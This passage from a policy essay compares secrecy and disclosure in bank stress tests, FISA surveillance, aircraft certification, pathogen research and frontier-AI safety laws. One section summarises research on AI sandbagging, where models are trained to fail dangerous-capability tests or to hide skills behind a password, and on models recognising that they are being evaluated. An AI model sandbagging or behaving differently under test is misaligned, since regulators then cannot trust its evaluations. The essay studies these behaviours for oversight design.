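The remedy was much weaker than the reasoning. Ginsburg left the scanners in use because switching them off would have disrupted airport security, and he told the TSA to act promptly but set no deadline. The TSA published a proposal in March 2013, twenty months after the ruling, and its final rule in March 2016. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since the ruling, and about six since the TSA had made the scanners standard.

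Much of the original dispute was over by then. Congress had required software that replaced the body images with a generic outline, and the TSA had removed the X-ray machines that couldn't use it. In December 2015, with the rule still unfinished, the TSA announced that some passengers could no longer choose a pat-down instead of a scan. The court could have let the TSA keep using the scanners but ordered that its authority to do so would lapse if it didn't issue a final rule within, say, eighteen months.

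### What closed oversight can catch

If part of a safety rule has to stay secret, somebody other than the public must check it. The usual substitutes have different weaknesses.

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed court review | Officials breaking the terms of a rule, if the judges learn of it | A bad legal argument that nobody is present to oppose |
| Cleared advisers | Technical mistakes and impractical requirements | Assumptions shared by everyone who gets clearance |
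| Inspectors general and auditors | Skipped steps, poor records and unexplained changes | Whether the policy is wise or the law allows it, if their task is only to check compliance |
| Legislative briefings | A conflict with what legislators intended | Anything that officials leave out and members don't know to ask about |
| Later declassification | Most mistakes that left a written record | Harm that happened before the release |

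The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is an unusually good test of these substitutes, because several operated at once and the public later learned what they had missed. Its federal judges approve national-security surveillance, mostly in secret. In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, though not what people said, on the President's authority and without the court's approval. The court approved the collection in May 2006 under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The statute was public, but hardly anyone knew that the judges had accepted that everybody's call records were relevant. In June 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

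The court did act on serious violations, but the judges learned of them only because the government told them. The court had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that met a standard of suspicion. In January 2009, the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. The violations had gone on for more than two and a half years. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and he restricted the NSA's access.

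The court was less reliable on whether the programme was legal. More than a dozen of its judges approved the programme over seven years after hearing only the government's side, and the court didn't issue an opinion fully explaining its reading of section 215 until August 2013, after the leak. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York heard both sides and ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme, although a lower court had upheld it in 2013.

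Congress didn't provide the missing scrutiny. Its intelligence committees knew about the bulk collection programme, and in 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing the interpretation. The government had written a classified explanation for members to read before that year's vote to renew section 215. The House Intelligence Committee offered briefings instead of circulating the document to the rest of the House, so many members voted without knowing how the government interpreted the statute. The public versions of the Justice Department inspector general's 2007 and 2008 reports on section 215 didn't reveal the bulk collection either.

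Officials had a serious argument for secrecy, because in surveillance the legal interpretation can reveal the method. A court that announces that all call records are relevant has more or less revealed that the government collects them, and terrorists might then stop using telephones. However, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case where the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In AI testing, requirements are usually easier to separate from methods, because a developer already knows that the government is testing its model, and officials can publish what they require without revealing their attack code.

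In 2015 Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The law also required the government to declassify the surveillance court's significant opinions as far as practicable, or at least publish a summary, and it provided for outside lawyers with security clearances to argue before the court in important cases. These lawyers address the worst weakness of closed review, but they can't ask uncleared colleagues for help or warn the public about what they learn.

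The government's choice of whom to clear also matters. While comments on the nuclear rule were still open, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shared its restricted drafts with the Nuclear Energy Institute and two states, which had clearance and, in the agency's view, a need to know. The agency said it wasn't asking the industry for comments on the rule and received no private ones. Even so, no independent critic had the same access. An AI regulator could easily repeat this, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. It should clear some specialists who have no financial stake in the result, and let them publish their conclusions after officials remove only the details that would cause harm.

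## Publishing tests and approval criteria: banks, aircraft and pathogen research

Apart from security concerns, regulators may keep a test secret because a company that knows what is on it could prepare its product to pass without making the product any safer. American bank regulators relied on this argument for more than a decade, and it is probably the best reason for keeping parts of an AI safety test from the developers who have to pass it.

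### Criteria, method and test items

Suppose a regulator tests whether a model can break into computer networks, and holds back any model that succeeds at more than half of the tasks. The criteria are the skill being tested and the cutoff. The method is how the regulator runs and scores the test, including which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. The items are the tasks and their solutions.

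A developer that has the test items can game the test. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, it wants a low score here, so it could train the model to fail these particular tasks while leaving its general hacking skill intact. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues got models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless ones. They also trained some models to hide a skill unless the user supplied a password.

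Publishing a test method lets companies game the test if their product can detect when it is being tested. In 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise its laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA could hardly have kept the laboratory procedure secret, because carmakers run the test themselves. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in normal driving.

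Publishing the criteria is much less risky than publishing the tests. A developer that reduces its model's hacking skill until it falls below the published limit has done what the regulator wanted. Developers can game a criterion that only roughly tracks the danger. For example, if the threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, a developer could stop just short of it and still have a model as capable as some above it. Hiding the number would prevent this, but it would leave honest developers unsure whether the rule applied to them. The regulator would do better to find a criterion that tracks the danger more closely.

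### What leaks do to AI tests

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs from public software projects. The bugs and their solutions are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam tested for memorisation by giving models a bug's description, but not the code, and asking which file contained the bug. Models named the correct file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of the tasks, but at most 53 percent of the time on bugs from projects outside the benchmark.

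The gap suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmark's projects in training. That could be the solutions themselves or just general knowledge of the projects, which are famous and will have been covered extensively in the training data. In either case, the score is a poor guide to how well a model would do on unfamiliar code.

Developers can also inflate a score without seeing any test questions in advance. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. Singh and colleagues also estimated that training on even a limited amount of the site's data could raise performance on similar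 questions by up to 112 percent in relative terms. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The remedy for repeated attempts is more disclosure, because outsiders can discount a lucky score only if they know how many versions a company tried.

Keeping test items secret doesn't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected records of models in tests and in ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that can do this might behave more safely in tests than in use, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Developers and regulators can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and checking models after release.

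An AI regulator could therefore publish its criteria and most of its method, and keep the current test items secret. It could also publish a few sample items, and release each set after retiring it, so that outsiders could look for ambiguous tasks and wrong answers. It would have to remove the dangerous details from any attack code first. The classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 keeps far more than the test items secret.

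### Why the Federal Reserve hid its models

Since 2009, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has tested whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes a scenario in which, say, unemployment reaches 10 percent and house prices fall by 30 percent. Its models estimate each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. Since 2020, the results have helped set each bank's capital requirement. The Fed calculates a buffer by adding four quarters of planned dividends to the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point. If a bank's ratio fell from 12 to 9 percent and its planned dividends equaled 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 3.5 percent of those assets.

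The Fed published the scenarios and each bank's results, but not the full models. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), its then chairman, Ben Bernanke, acknowledged that bankers called the models a "black box". He feared that if the Fed published them, banks would stop measuring risk in their own ways and adopt the Fed's. All models have blind spots, so a "model monoculture" would expose every bank to the same mistake.

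The Fed gave two more reasons for secrecy in the Federal Register (2019). Banks could use the details to change their businesses to improve their test results without reducing their risks. They might also crowd into the same assets. If banks could see that the models underestimated losses on office loans, for example, they would all have a reason to make more of those loans. A collapse in office prices would then hit all the banks at once and harm the wider public.

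The Fed also conceded that publishing more would have benefits. Academics could suggest improvements, the public could judge whether the models were sound, and a bank could work out how much capital it would need if it bought a portfolio of loans. According to Bernanke, publishing individual banks' losses from the first test in 2009 helped restore confidence, although ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Many analysts had warned before the test that publishing these losses would be destabilising.

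In 2019 the Fed compromised by publishing some important equations, along with hypothetical loan portfolios and the losses its models predicted for them. Outsiders could see roughly how the models treated a risky mortgage, but couldn't reproduce the whole test. The Fed refused requests to give extra information to banks alone, because its practice was to tell banks nothing about the test that it didn't also tell the public. That is a good principle for AI too, because a developer that sees a test method privately has the same opportunity to game it as if it were published, while outsiders can't check whether the method is any good.

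### How strong the gaming argument is for banks

One commenter on the Fed's 2017 draft of that compromise argued that full disclosure had ruined an earlier stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that support much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator published its model in full, and both companies were passing the test shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

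Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator hadn't re-estimated its model as new mortgage data arrived, and that its house price scenario was too mild. This is better evidence that a published model can become outdated than that the companies gamed it. Disclosure still contributes to this problem if a regulator avoids updates because each one needs a new rulemaking, but a regulator can also neglect a secret model.

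Banks also found ways to prepare for the secret test. Marcia Cornett, Kristina Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test started, then let them fall back. Banks could do this knowing only the test's date. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed reported in 2019 that large banks' portfolios had become more alike since the tests began, and that banks with poor results shifted their holdings towards those of banks with good results. Publishing the equations could make both problems worse, but secrecy had not prevented them.

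In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams set out a theoretical model in which a bank that can't predict the test avoids some useful investments for fear of failing. Revealing the regulator's model solves this problem but encourages banks to game the test. They conclude that partial disclosure can be best, depending on how much banks like risk and how costly a capital shortfall would be. An AI developer that couldn't predict a test might similarly abandon a useful and harmless feature, such as helping customers find flaws in their own software.

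### The lawsuit and the 2025 proposal

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, and other business groups sued the Fed. They argued that the Fed should have put the models and scenarios through notice and comment because these determined how much capital each bank had to hold. They didn't ask the court to end stress tests. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

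The Federal Reserve's detailed proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (October 2025), presented the equations, variables and coefficients of the system's 21 component models for comment, with the reasons for choosing them and the alternatives. Under the proposal, the Fed would take comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models, and would answer substantive comments before making the change.

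*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), would define a change as "material", and so require comment on it, if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average by at least 0.1. The Fed could make smaller changes without comment but would list them afterwards. An AI regulator could copy this by replacing test items freely and seeking comment only when a new method would noticeably change which models pass.

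The proposed calendar would also limit banks' ability to tailor their holdings to the scenario. The Fed would test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 30 September and publish the draft scenario for comment around 15 October, when most of the holdings to be tested were already fixed. But banks would know the models all year and have new guides that make scenarios easier to predict, so they could still favour assets for which the models project smaller losses.

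Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the package. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would buy risky assets whose losses the models underestimated, and use temporary hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also expected comments to lower capital requirements over time, because banks would object only to models that raised their requirements. He thought the Fed should have asked whether to publish the models before publishing them, since it couldn't take them back.

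Barr's most concrete objection was to the changes in the models themselves. He calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed's staff expected no material change in overall capital requirements, mainly because a new model of banks' revenue would offset the others. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model used the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, which gave banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

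Aiken and colleagues accepted that disclosure could encourage a monoculture and that public comment could delay changes while risks built up. They thought public accountability, better models and better planning by banks were worth those drawbacks. Barr pointed out that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate how much gaming would reduce capital. That is a serious gap, because the two sides disagree about the size of this effect.

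### What happened in 2026

The Federal Reserve received only five comments on its draft 2026 stress test scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). One commenter couldn't reproduce some of the Fed's figures from the published documents. Public comment is a good way to find such gaps. Six trade associations argued that the recession scenario was too severe and implausible, according to FindKnowDo's *Banking Associations Urge Fed to Revise 2026 Stress Tests*.

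Barr had predicted this one-sided pressure. But the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final scenarios on 4 February that were substantially similar to the draft, so the pressure achieved little that year. It may achieve more over many years, particularly if nobody with an interest in stricter tests learns to understand the models.

The Fed also decided to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the decision an example of the stagnation he had warned about. The Fed still ran the test, and all 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements in June, with $708 billion in projected loan losses. The results didn't affect how much capital the banks had to hold, as the Federal Reserve (2026) had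 already announced.

The freeze was a drawback of taking comments, because a bank that had become riskier since 2025 didn't have to hold more capital to cover the added risk. It may not happen again, because the Fed was publishing every model at once and had extended the comment period by a month, to 21 February 2026. In later years, it will need comments only on the scenarios and material changes.

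The Fed adopted its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The two final rules largely follow the proposals. Twelve days earlier, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) had reported that two additions came from public comments. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count whichever causes the larger loss, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline. This should make it harder for a bank to arrange its trades around one expected shock.

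From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the package to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging makes planning easier, but a sudden increase in a bank's risk will at first raise its buffer by only half as much as it would without averaging. Barr dissented again, saying that the test would lack credibility.

Nobody knows yet whether he is right about gaming. The best evidence will be whether, after the 2027 test, banks buy assets for which the published models predict lower losses than the banks' own models do. Researchers can look for this now that the equations are public.

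To get around the dispute, Barr had also suggested separating capital requirements from stress test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The Fed could then keep its test unpredictable without making each bank's capital depend directly on a secret formula. An AI regulator could similarly base approval on a published test and use a changing, secret one to look for dangers the first missed. Without a published rule for what happens when the secret test finds a danger, though, that test would in effect decide approval.

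### What Boeing left out

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed a total of 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in 2017. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how to train pilots said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA received information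 about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact, which made its importance hard to see.

Boeing also didn't share a 2012 simulator result with the FAA. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

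Pilots knew even less about MCAS, because in 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training standards. A jury acquitted one of those pilots of fraud in 2022.

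After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency instruction that explained how to respond but didn't name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later. The FAA also estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

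This was a failure of disclosure to regulators and users. Public commenters couldn't have warned the FAA about MCAS, because they would have needed facts that Boeing had kept from the FAA's own engineers. Open consultation on an AI safety rule wouldn't catch a similar omission either, such as a developer not telling the regulator that it had made its model more capable after the official test.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also limits when the FAA can let a manufacturer's employees approve new and unusual designs on its behalf, and requires the FAA to approve the employees who do such work. It protects manufacturers' employees from retaliation if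 they report safety problems. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to report significant changes to a model after testing, with protection for staff who notice that their company hasn't reported them.

The FAA did invite public comment later, in August 2020, when it proposed the changes Boeing would have to make before the planes could fly again. It received more than 200 comments. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, wanted the technical documents so that independent experts could check the repair. The FAA withheld much of the material as Boeing's confidential commercial information, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2023. The public could therefore comment on a summary of the repair but had to rely on the FAA's assessment of the evidence behind it.

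### Open rules and closed reviews for pathogens

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Leading researchers called for a pause in 1974. The next year, about 140 people, mostly scientists, attended an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, then brought more people into the debate. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, held a two-day public meeting in February 1976 and invited critics to give evidence. When he issued guidelines that June, he also published an explanation of how he had dealt with their objections. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of laboratory containment, so researchers and their neighbours could look up which precautions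 an experiment required.

Public control over the guidelines was limited, since scientists wrote most of the text and it bound only researchers with NIH money. But people outside science could use the published text. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council paused the riskier experiments in the summer of 1976 and asked a board of residents to study them. The board recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and the city made those precautions law in 1977. NIH later relaxed the guidelines in stages as researchers gained experience with the technique.

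The government was much less open about research that could make viruses more dangerous. It paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for reviewing proposals. The framework listed eight criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

The criteria were public, but HHS kept its reviews confidential and didn't name the reviewers. In February 2019, *Science* reported that the department had approved two experiments on bird flu. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected in the *Washington Post* that the public couldn't see how the reviewers had weighed the benefits against the risk of a pandemic. Without the reasons, outsiders couldn't tell how strictly the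 reviewers had applied the "no safer method" criterion.

Officials had some reason to keep the process confidential. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and reviewers may speak more freely in private or fear harassment if they are named. But those reasons don't justify withholding a short statement of why HHS approved an experiment. The department could have removed experimental details and published the statement when it awarded the funding.

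The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, recommended changes to the framework in 2023. It found the definition of risky research too narrow because it could miss a fairly mild virus that became dangerous only after researchers modified it. The board also called for more transparency about the reviews. GAO reported the same year that HHS hadn't explained clearly which proposals funders should send for review. HHS had reviewed only three projects in about five years, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether dangerous proposals were rare or funders weren't forwarding them.

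The White House asked for public views in September 2023 and published a broader policy in May 2024, which gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a replacement. He gave them 120 days and told them to include a public source of information about the research. The deadline passed that September without a new policy, and researchers went into 2026 without the detailed definition they needed to know which experiments were allowed.

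### How far the comparisons go

These few cases are not a random sample. People know what Boeing withheld because investigators could demand its documents after two crashes. A company that withheld something equally important but had no accident wouldn't appear in the record. Nor would a secret bank test that prevented a crisis, since nobody can identify a crisis that didn't happen.

The outcomes also have too many possible causes to be credited to disclosure. The fears of 1976 faded partly because the early experiments turned out to be less dangerous than some people expected, and they would have been no more dangerous under secret guidelines. The 2008 mortgage crash was so severe that many models failed even though no company had gamed them. The evidence of cause is better for the 737 MAX, because investigators could trace particular omissions to particular decisions about training and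 design. That evidence supports disclosure to regulators and pilots, but it is of little help in deciding whether an AI regulator should publish its test questions.

The problem is in some ways easier for frontier AI than for banks. The Fed can't replace its equations every year without unsettling capital requirements, whereas an AI regulator can write new tasks that measure the same skill. But good tasks on cyberattacks or virology require scarce experts and may take months to write, while a developer can train a model on leaked tasks in days. The regulator could measure the effect of a leak by giving each model both the old tasks and a new set of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the old tasks would be direct evidence of gaming, or at least of contamination.

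## Disclosing the safety rules that companies write

Most of the detailed rules for testing frontier models come from the companies that build them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. At first, a developer could rewrite its framework at any time without telling anyone. The EU's code of practice and laws in three American states now limit that freedom, but none gives the public a chance to comment before a framework changes.

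### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold BIS had proposed for its reports. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website and follow it. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires the framework to cover subjects including how the developer sets its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, decides whether to release a model, and manages the risks of using a model internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests because the state doesn't prescribe any, but the state's attorney general can seek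 a penalty if the developer doesn't follow them.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs explaining.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer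 can include all this in its system card, the document that companies often publish with a model to describe its tests.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This description is a little like a Vaughn index, but no judge routinely checks it.

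A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public may therefore learn nothing about a company's most capable model until the company releases it.

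### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended bill, as published by the New York State Senate, copies most of California's disclosure duties, including the 30-day deadline and the rules on redaction. It adds a requirement that a framework describe the company's approach "in detail". A company that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

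An earlier version of RAISE would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended transparency rules do not require this.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator has broad power to write regulations under the Act, a power California's agency lacks. This gives the public an indirect way to comment on frameworks, because New York agencies normally have to take comments on proposed regulations. For example, people could comment on how specific a framework must be to meet the "in detail" requirement. A bill listed in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) would require the regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks, but it was still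 in committee in May 2026.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the report must cover material deviations from the framework, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see what the developer redacted from its public documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

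The audits test a company only against its own promises, so a developer with a vague framework may pass more easily than one that promised something specific. Other states still found audits hard to adopt. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, with only a summary going to the attorney general and none of it open to public requests, but the legislature dropped even this limited requirement. New York removed its own audit requirement after months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

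The EU code requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than the American laws do, but less to the public. A developer that signs the safety chapter must send the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally a report on each covered model before release. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. But the developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

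| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees of the framework | Full text, with redactions | Full text "in detail", with redactions | Full text, with redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Who routinely gets the unredacted text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The auditor | The AI Office |
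| Yearly independent audit of compliance | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Public comment before a framework changes | No | No | No | No |

### What follows from having no comment round

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help someone with biological weapons. On 1 March, the company drops the promise, and on 2 March it releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under California's law, it could wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

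The transparency report would at least reveal on 2 March that no outsider had tested the model. But for four weeks, anyone who compared the release with the framework on the company's website would be reading an outdated rule. The law allows this delay in disclosure, and the attorney general probably couldn't penalise the company, since it had withdrawn the promise before acting against it.

The company also wouldn't have to respond to objections. An agency that ignored a serious objection to a rule could lose in court, but a developer only has to give the public a justification, and SB 53 sets no standard for how good it must be. Critics can write to the company or the newspapers, but by then the model is already in use.

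Requiring a full comment period for every change could delay a company that wanted to tighten its safeguards after discovering a danger, and it might persuade companies to write vaguer frameworks that seldom need amending. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. A developer could tighten its framework immediately, but would have to publish any change that loosened it, along with its reasons, 30 days before relying on the change. Companies and critics would sometimes disagree about whether a change tightened or loosened the framework, and in doubtful cases the company should wait the 30 days.

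### Late reports in 2025

Before these laws, disclosure depended on companies' promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Several then released models and explained how they had tested them only later or not at all.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said the first release was experimental, although ordinary users could try the model in its app. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

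SB 53 would now make a delay like xAI's unlawful for any covered model. Google's explanation might still be valid, because the law doesn't count a model as released when outsiders get it mainly for development or evaluation. That exception is sensible for a small group of testers but would be hard to justify for a consumer app.

The law does less about thin reports. It asks for summaries, and a company could arguably summarise months of testing in a paragraph.

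### The first dispute over compliance

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

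OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

OpenAI may well have meant this. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it after critics objected, and judged for itself whether the model met the condition. Someone reading a draft might easily have asked whether the sentence meant "and" or "or", and OpenAI could have fixed it quickly. The Midas Project also couldn't sue for a penalty, because only California's attorney general can do that.

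The dispute bears on whether SB 53 can work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because governments don't yet know enough to write good rules, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

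The two overlap more than they seem to, since Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it learns of serious incidents. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices the state has yet to make. The OpenAI dispute suggests that this choice needs to be made first, because nobody can verify compliance with a sentence that can be read in two ways.

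The report discloses that one of its writers now works for the California office that receives developers' filings, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties show how few people work on these questions without a connection to regulators or developers, but they are no reason to dismiss the report.

### How developers change their own rules

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, but didn't hold a public comment period on the rewrite.

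Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and the new version dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone wouldn't make the world safer if less careful companies carried on. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

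That argument is serious, and Anthropic published it with the new policy. But the pause commitment mattered because it would be hard to keep, and the people who had relied on it did not learn it was gone until the decision was final. *Time* reported that Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft with Anthropic's permission. So at least one outsider, whom Anthropic chose, could object in time.

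SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to explain the change. In December 2025, the company had published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. If the two documents are legally separate, the 30-day duty applies only to the compliance framework. In that case, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

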